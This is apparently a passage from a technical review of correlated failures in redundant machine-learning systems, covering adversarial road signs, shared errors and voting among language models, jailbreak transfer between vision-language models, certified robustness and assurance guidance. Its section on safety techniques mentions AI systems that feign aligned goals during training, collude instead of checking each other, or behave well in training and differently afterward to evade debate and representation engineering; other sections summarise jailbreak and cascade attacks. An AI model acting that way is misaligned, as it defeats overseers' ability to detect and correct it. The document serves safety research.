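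Suppose a designer combined the sign readers of C1 and C2 into a system that missed a stop sign only if both readers missed it. Of the six altered stop signs available, two fooled C2, and neither of those fooled C1. The designer might conclude that the two readers fail independently, or even that C1 is less likely to fail when C2 does.

The evidence for that comes from two signs, which fooled C2 but not C1. Even if half of all signs that fool C2 also fooled C1, there would be a one-in-four chance that neither of two such signs fooled C1. Repeating each run three times does not help, because the repeated runs use the same sign. The four signs that fooled neither car do not help either, because they produced no failures to compare.

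Testing more signs of the same kind would make the estimate more precise, but only for attackers who prepare signs in that way. Nobody in the test designed a sign to fool C1 and C2 together. Nor did anyone choose the best of many surrogates for each target, a method that had greatly raised success against the deepfake detectors. The independence premise must hold for every input an attacker might produce, and a test in which the attacks fail covers only the inputs that one team produced from one set of surrogates.

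Tests of separate products can also miss a component that the products share. According to *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026), several face-recognition services run on the same commercial systems, such as Amazon Rekognition or Tencent Cloud. An engineer who combined two such services could be buying the same model twice. An attacker can also buy access to that model, and the paper's attack needs at most $100 of queries. Companies usually disclose which system they use, so an engineer can usually find this common cause of failure by asking.

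### Incidents in the field

None of these studies documents a field incident in which one crafted input defeated redundant learned components. The closest record involves ordinary objects. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) discusses 16 crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. The researchers recorded a car with and without flashing emergency lights through a Tesla's front camera and ran open-source detectors on the video. The detectors' confidence stayed above 0.9 with the lights off but swung widely with them on, at times falling below 0.4 in three detectors of different designs (YOLOv9, SSD and Faster R-CNN).

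The lights could plausibly make several camera channels fail at once, and an attacker could buy them online. But this does not show why the Teslas crashed, because Feldman and colleagues did not have Tesla's detector and investigators had named driver distraction as a primary cause. The lights were also not designed to fool a detector.

The absence of a documented attack is weak evidence of safety, because it depends on how often people try and how often investigators notice. If attackers had made 20 attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, and investigators had a 10% chance of recognising each success, there would still be a 36% chance of no recorded case. If nobody had tried, the record would not show whether an attack would work. An altered sign is easy to remove before anyone inspects the scene, and Feldman and colleagues note that neither the car industry nor the US road-safety regulator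 had published findings on the technical causes of the 16 crashes. The record supports only the claim that such attacks have not been common enough for these researchers to cite one.

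## Shared errors and shared weaknesses among language models

Engineers now build redundant systems out of language models, in which one model checks another's answer or several vote on whether a program is correct. Designers often pick models from different providers, hoping that they make different mistakes. But coding agents from different providers often made the same geometry mistake, and much larger studies have found that models also tend to share errors on ordinary questions, with no attacker involved.

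### How often models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often pairs of models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. They used data from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's, which covered 349 models, and Stanford University's Helm, which covered 71. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average on Helm, compared with 33% if both had guessed at random among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing.

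Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions, and a system releases an answer only if they agree. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of questions. If they also choose at random among the three wrong options, they give the same answer on a third of these questions, so the system releases a wrong answer to 1.3% of all questions. If they instead agree on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, the figure rises to 2.4%. Both figures assume that the models are wrong together no more often than chance, which is optimistic.

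Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same base architecture, agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers controlled for those similarities. On Helm, sharing a company was associated with 2.2 percentage points more agreement, and raising one model's accuracy by one standard deviation was associated with 5.5 points more. Replacing two mediocre models with two excellent ones will reduce errors, but the models will share more of the errors that remain. One model from Google and one from the company Writer picked the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

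Some of this agreement may not come from shared flaws. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even independent models would agree more often than they would by guessing at random. And if the answer key is wrong, two good models that both answer correctly are scored as making the same mistake.

Shared errors also make language models less reliable at checking each other's answers. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model tended to overrate those less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistakes.

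### Errors in forecasts

Forecasting is a useful second test because forecasts can be checked against what happened. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The error on a question is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude. Because the models might have learned some outcomes in training, Spiro removed the 154 questions on which all three were nearly certain and right. The average correlation barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.78.

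Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions. The study's measure of error also raises the correlation. For example, two forecasters who said 50% on every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because the outcomes are the same for both, even if nobody could have done better.

There is still good evidence that the models share mistakes. All three overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Their mean squared errors were also about twice that of the Metaculus community, so people had information or judgement that all three models lacked. These models are now several generations old, but Kim and colleagues' result on accuracy gives little reason to expect better models to make more independent errors.

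### The effective number of voters

A simple formula converts a correlation into a number of independent voters. Suppose *N* voters have errors with the same variance σ², and every pair of voters has error correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is

σ² · (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

The average of *n* independent voters has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of voters:

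n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For ten agents with a correlation ρ of 0.68, the effective number of agents is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) = 10 / 7.12, or about 1.4. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 1.47.

| Error correlation | 3 voters count as | 10 voters count as | 1,000 voters count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
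| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.68 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.68 between agents running the same model, across four families of small open models. In one experiment, copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet on which of two answers to a question was true. A single agent was right 70.2% of the time, and markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents were right between 66.0% and 69.6% of the time, so adding agents did not improve accuracy.

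Using different model families lowered the correlation to 0.40, so ten agents counted as 2.2 independent ones. No other tested remedy lowered it as much without a loss of accuracy, though giving ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, came close at 0.44.

Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference training, which teaches a model to favour the kinds of answer that raters prefer. When they compared versions of the open model Tulu 3 from before and after this training, the correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the larger one. The training that developers commonly use to make models helpful and safe could therefore make copies of a model fail together more often. All these correlations may be inflated because the questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions.

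### Panels of models from different companies

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven companies judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people was treated as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and a panel of any size with that correlation would be equivalent to no more than 2.6.

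The panel was right 72.0% of the time, while independent judges with the same error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. They were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 29 of those, so a rule that accepts only unanimous answers would have had a 9% error rate on the answers it accepted. With independent judges, that rate would have been close to zero.

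The best single judge scored 71.8%, practically the same as the panel, and on two other datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But a designer needs correct labels to know which judge is best. The average judge scored 67.5%, so the panel gained 4.5 points over a judge picked at random. Kohli also chose many sentence pairs on which people disagree, so some of the answers counted as shared errors may be reasonable readings.

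*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern on questions with more clear-cut answers. At least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

### What voting can still achieve

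The effective number describes how much the share of votes varies, not how often the majority is right. *Odds Law* (2026) separates the two. The accuracy of a large vote is limited by the questions that most models get wrong. Suppose nine tenths of the questions are easy, and each model is right on 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones. A single model is then right on 84% of all questions. A very large vote is right on every easy question and wrong on every hard one, so its accuracy is 90%, and adding more voters cannot improve it. If each model were instead right on 60% of the hard questions, a large enough vote would get everything right, even though the models' errors would still be correlated.

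Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, estimate the limit for panels of real models. They had 28 models approve or reject factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, programs and answers to trivia-like questions, collecting 174,384 votes. In their theory, each judge has a hidden score for every item and approves if the score falls on one side of a line. The correlation between hidden scores was about 0.6 for open models from different families. For identical judges that are each right with probability *p* and have hidden correlation ρ, even an infinitely large majority vote is wrong with probability

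Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *p* = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, this is about 14%. Infinitely many judges would cut the error rate only from 20% to 14%.

The correlation between hidden scores is higher than the correlation between errors, so it should not be used in the formula for effective voters. For two judges that are each wrong 20% of the time, a hidden correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.37, close to what Kohli measured. Both judges would be wrong on about 10% of items, instead of the 4% expected if their errors were independent. If the two models in the multiple-choice example failed together this often and gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the system would release a wrong answer to 6% of questions, more than four times the 1.3% calculated earlier.

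Li and Hai then used half of their items to choose how many approvals a panel should require, and tested the choice on the other half. Accounting for the relative harm of wrong approvals and wrong rejections reduced the average loss from 60.3 under a simple majority to 52.5. Also accounting for the measured correlations reduced it only slightly more, to 50.8. Measuring correlation is therefore worthwhile, but it doesn't restore the protection that independent judges would give.

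If a panel of language models has five members from one family and one from each of two others, a simple vote lets the largest family decide. *Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes that each family first vote among its own members and then cast a single vote. This helps only under certain conditions, including that no family is usually wrong.

### Predicting which models will fail together

Since company names are a poor guide, a designer would like to tell from a model's behaviour whether it will fail independently of another. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to do this using only the text that models write. They collected about 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. Their measure works as follows:

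1. Compress two models' responses separately with an ordinary compression program, then compress them joined together.
2. If joining them saves a lot of space, the two texts share patterns, and the models count as close.
3. Repeat this after scrambling the order of the characters, and remove the part of the distance that the scrambled text explains. What remains reflects how the models put text together, not just which characters they use.

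They then gave the same models questions from ten benchmarks and measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answer, beyond what the models' error rates and the appeal of each wrong answer would explain. On this scale, 0 means chance and 1 is the maximum. The closest pairs averaged 0.167 and the most distant pairs 0.086. Grouping pairs by similarity in meaning, a more obvious measure, gave nearly equal averages of 0.141 and 0.139.

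The relationship is weak but consistent in direction. After adjusting for accuracy and similarity in meaning, the rank correlation was −0.216. It was negative on all ten benchmarks but clearly different from zero on only four. Tieman and Markou did not test whether panels of distant models make better decisions. Even the most distant pairs shared more errors than expected by chance, so the method can help rank candidate pairs but is not enough to establish that a pair is independent.

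### How many attacks defeat a pool of models

No attacker chooses the ordinary questions on which correlations are measured, so a better guide to deliberate attacks is the score that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used on their pools of digit classifiers, which they call Systemic Adversarial Robustness. It is the smallest number of attacks that together defeat a chosen share of a pool, divided by the pool's size. The low-, medium- and high-diversity pools had nearly the same average accuracy on normal images (98.0%, 98.3% and 99.2%), so accuracy would not have revealed that the high-diversity pool held up better under attack.

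The researchers then applied the score to two pools of language models, one with eight models from five developers and the other with five Qwen models and one Llama model. For each of 100 harmful requests, they counted how many distinct attacks it took until enough models had complied with at least one. They trained every model further on text written by DeepSeek-R1 and counted again, then did the same with text from Claude Opus 4.6.

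| Pool and target | Original | After DeepSeek-R1 text | After Claude text as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models, all defeated | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Eight models, half defeated | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |
| Six models, all defeated | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Six models, half defeated | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |

Training on a shared teacher's text made both pools easier to defeat, though the two teachers had very different effects on the two pools. The average number of attacks needed to defeat all eight models fell from 5.408 to 4.072 after the first round.

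Part of the fall could come from each model becoming easier to defeat by itself, since further training can weaken a model's refusals regardless of who wrote the training text. In a separate pool of ten small models, individual robustness fell by 5.3%, while the pool's score, measured at 85% of models, fell by 15.0%. The larger fall in the pool's score suggests that the models also came to share more weaknesses. A comparison pool in which each model learned from a different teacher would separate the two effects more clearly.

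The score fits systems in which an attacker can try several inputs against separate services, because it counts a model as defeated if any of the inputs works on it. If the models vote, the attacker needs one input that defeats enough of them at the same time. Even when it takes four attacks to defeat every model in a pool, the first may defeat a majority. The rows for half the pool are therefore more informative for voting systems. After both rounds of training, one attack was enough on average to defeat half of the six models.

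### Image attacks that do not transfer

The strongest contrary evidence comes from vision-language models. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open models with images meant to make a model answer harmful requests that it should refuse. Every image worked on the model it was prepared for, but almost none worked on any other model. Sharing a vision or language component made no difference, and neither did preparing one image against eight models at once.

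Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, attacked Chameleon, a family of models that converts images and text into a common form before processing them. Their images made the attacked model give harmful answers to as many as 72.5% of test requests but, as with Schaeffer's models, did not transfer to other models. Schaeffer's models connect separate vision and language components, so the lack of transfer does not depend on that design.

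Adversarial images transferred when the models were closely related. Schaeffer and colleagues prepared an image against one model and tried it on three others that had started from the same parameters but learned from additional data. A grading model rated the harmfulness of the three models' responses at 40% to 60%, compared with about 15% before the attack and 87.5% for the model the image was prepared against. When they prepared an image against eight models closely related to a target, the target's score came close to the maximum. But training the connection between the vision and language components in two stages instead of one stopped transfer entirely.

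An attacker who has only a surrogate may fail against a redundant system's independently built second model. But researchers with access to all eight models found one image that defeated all of them, in about as many steps as it took to defeat a single model. As with ensembles trained to be diverse, low transfer did not make a joint attack hard.

The protection may also be limited to this type of attack. Nie and colleagues' images, which make a model describe a different picture, transferred to ten commercial models at an average rate of 77.1%. Attacks that mislead a model about what an image shows may transfer more easily than attacks that override its refusals. Gupta and colleagues, who think images behave like internal signals in these models, found that text jailbreaks often transferred where image jailbreaks had not. A second model that reads the same text as the first may therefore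 give less protection than the image experiments suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues stress that their failure to find transferable images does not show that none exist, and that better methods might have succeeded.

### Whether safety techniques fail together

Whether failures are shared also matters for the techniques that developers use to make a model safe. Defence in depth means using several protections so that a system stays safe when some of them fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, it is 0.1.

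They compare seven techniques for training or designing AI systems to behave as intended, and ask which of seven conditions could make each one fail:

- Cost: the technique is so expensive, or weakens the system so much, that developers won't use it.
- Capability: the system becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- Deception: early in training, the system learns to pretend to share its developers' goals.
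- Collusion: AI systems that should check each other cooperate instead.
- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes the system behave badly in general.
- Evaluation: judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Generalisation: good behaviour in training turns into dangerous behaviour elsewhere.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could make it fail |
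|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training rewards high ratings | Capability, deception, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation |
| AI feedback | A model rates answers against written rules | The same five, plus collusion |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same six as AI feedback |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation; perhaps cost |
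| Representation engineering | Engineers find and adjust internal signals for concepts such as honesty | Deception, generalisation |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Cost, capability; perhaps collusion |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among AIs, then trains them on the combined results | Cost, deception, collusion, generalisation |

The first three are cheap and fit the way companies already train models, but all three could fail under five of the seven conditions. Adding AI feedback to human feedback therefore provides limited redundancy, a little like adding a second network trained on the same images. Dung and Mai suggest more research on combining debate with representation engineering because the two methods have mostly different weaknesses, though both depend on the system generalising safely from its training.

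The table shows which conditions techniques share, not how often they fail together. Two techniques could both be vulnerable to deception and still fail on different systems, and one likely condition could matter more than the other six combined. The entries are judgements, which Dung and Mai call exploratory, rather than test results. The table also leaves out monitoring and safety testing, which might catch failures that the training techniques miss, so it does not show whether a company's full set of safeguards is redundant.

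A more basic objection is that correlations between conditions matter little if the AI system itself is an intelligent adversary, because it could cause several failures on purpose, including ones that would rarely coincide by chance. Attackers pose the same problem for a failure rate measured on random demands. The objection undermines any probability calculated from the table, but the table can still be used to find shared weaknesses. For example, neither debate nor representation engineering reliably guards against a system that behaves well throughout training and differently afterward, so a system trying to evade both would do best to behave that way.

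## Proofs that no single input defeats every channel

Attackers may fail to find an input that fools every channel because they searched badly, as the retests of diverse ensembles showed. A certificate removes that doubt. It is a proof that no altered version of an image, within a stated perturbation budget, fools enough channels to defeat the system. The proof holds however strongly the channels' failures are correlated and however much the attacker knows, so the safety argument no longer needs to assume that the channels fail independently.

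### Joint robustness

Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, worked out certificates for three combination rules. For one image, its correct label and a budget, the system is robust under each rule if the following holds:

- **Unanimity.** No altered image makes all the models give the same wrong answer.
- **Majority.** No altered image makes more than half of the models give the same wrong answer.
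- **Averaging.** No altered image gives a wrong class the highest average score.

Under the first two rules, the system rejects an image when too few models agree. A rejection counts as safe, so an attacker may still be able to force a handover to the driver. For detectors that output only "obstacle" or "no obstacle", the unanimity definition also fits a vehicle that brakes if any channel detects an obstacle.

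### Why separate certificates are pessimistic

Engineers can reuse existing tools that certify one model at a time. If a system requires its models to agree unanimously, one certified model is enough, because the models can never all agree on a wrong answer when one of them provably gives the right answer for every perturbation within the budget. In a majority vote among five models, three certified models are enough.

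These conditions are valid but stricter than necessary. Suppose an attacker can only brighten or darken an image, by an amount *s* between −1 and 1. Model A scores the right answer above the wrong one by a margin of 0.6 + *s*, and model B by 0.7 − *s*. A fails only when *s* is below −0.6 and B only when *s* is above 0.7, so no value of *s* fools both. Certifying each model separately can't show this, because neither is robust over the whole range. The average margin is 0.65 for every *s*, so the averaged model can be certified.

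Jonas and Evans prove that a certificate for the averaged model always covers the unanimity rule as well:

1. Let *t* be the right class and *u* any wrong one. The certificate guarantees that the average score for *t* is higher than the average score for *u* on every altered image within the budget.
2. The models' margins, meaning each model's score for *t* minus its score for *u*, therefore add up to a positive number.
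3. Numbers with a positive sum cannot all be zero or negative, so at least one model scores *t* above *u*.
4. That model does not answer *u*, so the models cannot all answer *u*. The same holds for every other wrong class.

The model that still classifies correctly can differ from one altered image to the next. In the example, B is correct on dark images and A on bright ones.

The average can be wrong even when no single input fools both models. If A's margin were 0.6 + 3*s*, it would fall to −2.4 at *s* = −1, where B's is 1.7, and the average would be wrong, although no *s* would fool both models. One badly fooled model can also outweigh a model that never errs, so certifying the average does not always work better than certifying each model separately. An engineer can try both methods and accept a proof from either.

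### Results on handwritten digits

Jonas and Evans first used an exact solver, which took up to four minutes per image and could handle only networks of two or three layers. For their main results they used a faster method that checks a larger region than the attacker can reach. Its certificates are valid, but it can fail to certify an image that is safe. They applied it to five-layer networks and let the attacker change each pixel by up to a tenth of its range.

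| Models | Certified, unanimity | Certified, averaging | Wrong on unaltered images, unanimity | Rejected, unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 72.7% | 72.7% | 5.0% | none |
| Two | 77.3% | 78.1% | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Five | 84.1% | 85.3% | 0.3% | 8.1% |
| Ten | 85.4% | 85.6% | 0.1% | 9.7% |

Using ten networks roughly halved the share of images without a certificate, from 27.3% to 14.4%, but took ten times the computation. The near-zero error rate is for unaltered images. The researchers apparently certified each network separately to get the unanimity certificates, because the theorem implies that joint certification would have produced at least as many of them as averaging did. If so, certifying the networks jointly added only about one percentage point, and most of the gain came from how the researchers trained them.

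In the group of ten, each network specialized in resisting changes to images of one digit. The specialist in 3s was certified robust on 84.2% of the 3s but on only 8.5% of all images. Specialization suits a unanimity rule, because one robust network is enough to prevent a unanimous wrong answer. It does not suit a majority vote, because each image has only one specialist and a vote among five needs three robust networks. Certifying each network separately covered almost no images under the majority rule with five networks.

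Having each network resist different wrong answers worked badly. When one network resisted changes toward even digits and the other resisted changes toward odd digits, the researchers could certify only 35.6% of images. Two such networks cannot agree on a wrong answer if both succeed on an image, but the researchers' methods took little account of this, so the low certified share does not show that an attack exists.

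### A combination rule that breaks certificates

Some systems run models in order and use the first one that can certify its answer. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows that such a cascade can be unsafe even if every certificate is valid. Suppose the first model has no certificate on an image, and the second certifies the answer "pedestrian". On a slightly altered image, the first model may certify "empty road", which then becomes the cascade's answer. Both certificates are valid, because the first model had no certificate on the original image.

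The researchers used this principle to build an attack. One cascade had supposedly certified and correct answers on 97% of test images, but its accuracy under attack was 11%. In almost all their experiments, the cascade's accuracy under attack was lower than the certified accuracy of its best single model. Mangal and colleagues also give a form of weighted voting that keeps certificates valid. An engineer therefore has to prove that the combination rule preserves the certificates of individual channels before relying on them.

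### Certified ensembles of larger networks

Most recent certificates use randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the model's most common answer. If that answer wins by a wide enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no change to the image smaller than a certain size, the certified radius, can alter the answer.

The certified radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*), where σ is the strength of the noise, *p* is the share of noisy copies that get the most common answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. If an ensemble raises *p* to 0.95, the radius grows to 0.82. Researchers estimate *p* from a sample, often of 100,000 noisy copies, so the certificate typically holds with 99.9% confidence. Smoothing works on any classifier without modification, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*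 (2026) notes, so it can treat an ensemble as one model.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, found that averaging three networks barely improved robustness. They proved that, for sufficiently smooth models, an ensemble is robust when its members have large margins and gradients that point in different directions. This matches the two linear classifiers with perpendicular gradients, where an input had to move 41% farther to fool both than to fool one. They also trained networks to have both properties. Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, trained five networks with different amounts of noise and gave more weight to the more robust ones.

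| Images and certified radius | One model | Ordinary ensemble | Ensemble trained for diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1.5 (Yang, Li and colleagues) | 21.9% | 24.2% | 30.3% |
| ImageNet, 2.0 (Yang, Li and colleagues) | 27.0% | 28.2% | 30.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 (Sadig and colleagues) | 15% | 20% | 23% |
| TinyImageNet, 0.3 (Sadig and colleagues) | 13% | 18% | 26% |

The figures are the shares of test images that the system classifies correctly and certifies at that radius. With diversity training, accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images fell from 54.6% for one model to 49.8%. *CEAR* reports larger relative gains, but it starts from weaker single models. At a radius of 1.0 on CIFAR-10, the 2021 ensemble had already reached 39.5%.

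Averaging networks that differ only in their random seed also helps. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) reports that averaging ten such networks on CIFAR-10 increased the average certified radius by 3% to 21%, depending on the training method. Averaging three networks on ImageNet increased it by 5% to 11%. Averaging makes the output vary less under noise, and the remaining variance follows the same formula as the effective number of voters, so most of the gain comes from the first three to five networks.

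The certificate measures how far an attacker must move the image to change the combined answer. It doesn't require the members to have separate weaknesses, so a larger radius is not evidence that the channels fail independently. A larger radius is therefore consistent with the finding that a new seed gives little protection against transferred attacks.

### Certificates for several sensors

When one model combines several inputs, certifying each input separately does not rule out an attack on more than one. Suppose a fused network's score for a pedestrian exceeds its threshold by 0.5. One proof shows that changes to the image can lower the score by at most 0.3, and another shows the same for changes to the lidar data. Neither change alone can push the score below the threshold, but an attacker who makes both may lower it by 0.6. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via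 Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that separate certificates do not combine in general, and derives a single certificate for text and images with a limit on the changes to each.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *MMCert*, also set a separate limit on each input, but count altered elements, such as pixels or frames, instead of measuring distance. Their system runs the model on many small random samples of the inputs and takes the most common answer. In a test on recognising emotions, each sample kept 5 of 108 video frames and 1,000 of 79,380 audio frames. If an attacker alters eight frames of each kind, about 61% of samples contain no altered frame. At worst, the attacker switches the other 39% from the leading answer to its rival, so the leading answer needs a lead of about 78 percentage points to be sure of winning. The system certified more than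 40% of test clips at this limit, while an older method with one limit for both inputs certified none. With ten altered frames of each kind, *MMCert* certified none either.

*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the certificate closest to a physical attack. The attacker may rotate the car ahead or change its distance, which alters both the camera image and the lidar data. The method divides the possible rotations into steps of 0.1°, tests each step under random noise on both sensors, and uses the smoothing theorem to cover the rotations in between. The table gives the share of 62 simulated scenes in which the network provably still detects the car with a confidence above 0.8.

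| Network | Sensors | Any rotation up to 30° | Any distance from 10 to 15 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8% | 27.4% |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% |

Adding a second sensor did not reliably help. FocalsConv was the best network for rotation but tied for the worst for distance, and CLOCs did worse than the camera alone for rotation. Huang and colleagues suggest that FocalsConv depends heavily on the image. CLOCs was the only network certified to locate the car accurately over the full ranges in any scene, and it was certified in 53.2% of scenes for rotation and 48.4% for distance.

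### Why the physical attacks fall outside these proofs

A certificate covers only the kind and size of change that its theorem describes. The smoothing results cover changes up to a certain straight-line distance, or radius, between the original and altered images, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. On a small CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 1.5 covers any change of up to about 7/255 per value, close to the usual limit. On a 224 × 224 photograph, a radius of 3.5, the largest in either set of ImageNet results, covers only changes of up to about 2/255 per value. The images that fooled ten commercial models changed values by up to 16/255, which at that size is a distance of up to about 24.

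A printed patch goes much further beyond the limit. One that covers 50 × 50 pixels and changes each value by 0.3 has a distance of about 26. Counting altered pixels suits patches better, because the size of each change doesn't matter, but the permitted numbers are small. For finding the road in camera and depth images, *MMCert* kept 9,000 of 465,750 camera pixels. With those settings, even a model that always gave the same answer could be certified against at most about 35 altered camera pixels, while a 50 × 50 patch alters 2,500.

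Lidar spoofing fits this kind of limit best, because a laser adds a countable number of points and the *MMCert* theorem covers added elements. But the *MMCert* road test used depth images, not lidar points.

The dented cone of Cao and colleagues is harder to certify against. Their budget limits how far points on the object's surface may move, while most certificates limit changes in the sensor data. *COMMIT* links the two kinds of limit when only one number varies, such as an angle, by testing 600 small steps. Testing ten numbers the same way would take 600¹⁰ combinations, or about 6 × 10²⁷, and a dented surface has far more than ten adjustable points.

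Scale is another limit. Jonas and Evans write that their methods cannot yet scale beyond tiny models. Smoothing works on much larger networks, but *COMMIT* used images of only 64 × 87 pixels, and its results come from a simulator. For models that combine images with language, *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes certifying the whole system, including how it follows instructions, as still challenging. Horváth and colleagues warn that their certificates do not yet extend to realistic changes, and that someone could misuse them to persuade regulators that they do.

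Using complete, separate detectors is one way to avoid having to limit how much an attacker can change the camera image. If a vehicle brakes when either the camera or the lidar detector reports an obstacle, a certificate for the lidar detector is enough to guarantee braking whatever the attacker does to the camera image, including adding a patch of any size. A network that fuses the two sensors' features loses this guarantee because a large enough change to the image can cancel the lidar evidence. Even with separate detectors, the lidar certificate would have to cover every change the attacker can make to the lidar data, and it would not prevent false braking.

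## Which independence claims an assurance case can still make

Certificates cover small changes to sensor data but not most physical attacks, so an engineer using two learned channels needs other premises about how they fail together. Several groups of safety engineers have published advice on this since 2020, but nearly all of it concerns accidental failures. An assurance case can claim less when it must also account for an attacker.

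### What the guidance recommends

The TIGARS project, a British-Japanese collaboration, studied how to assure self-driving vehicles. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, recommend diversity as a way to put less trust in any single learned component. They advise engineers not to assume that failures are independent, and to estimate the correlation from experiments where they can. They warn that diversity can make a system more complex and increase its attack surface. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, in *Mitigating potential deviations*, repeat the recommendations as practical guidance for the car industry.

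The project's test vehicle, a converted golf cart, measured distances with both a stereo camera and a lidar. A majority vote can't settle a disagreement between two sensors, so the engineers trusted the lidar and used the camera as a check. That choice reduces safety whenever the lidar is wrong and the camera is right. Estimating how often that happens requires data on how the two fail together.

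Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, Thales and other organisations, explain why such channels are hard to build. Companies generally use machine learning where no conventional program performs as well, so a second channel of similar quality usually has to be learned too. The designer must then show how far the two avoid common failures, which the white paper lists as an open challenge. It proposes five ways to make learned channels differ:

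| What differs | What the difference protects against |
|---|---|
| Training data | Corrupted or noisy training data |
| Kind of model, such as a decision tree and a neural network | Weaknesses specific to one kind of model |
| Development framework | Faults in the framework |
| Sensor inputs | Local weaknesses of a learned component |
| Hardware | Hardware failures |

The white paper leaves out cybersecurity, so these entries do not cover attacks. Two copies of one network give the same wrong answer to the same altered image, even on different hardware. In the transfer experiments, attacks were less likely to carry over between networks with different training data and architectures, but the size of the reduction varied with the attack.

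In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write that "there is no feasible way to validate failure independence", because some situations are hard for every perception system and testing does not cover them all. But they accept that engineers can justify modest confidence in independence and detect signs that it is missing.

Their remedy is a guard, a separate component that checks the learned parts and can override them. Of the designs they compare, they count only those with a conventionally built and verified guard as assured. For example, learned software can fly an unmanned aircraft while an ordinary navigation system keeps it inside a permitted block of airspace.

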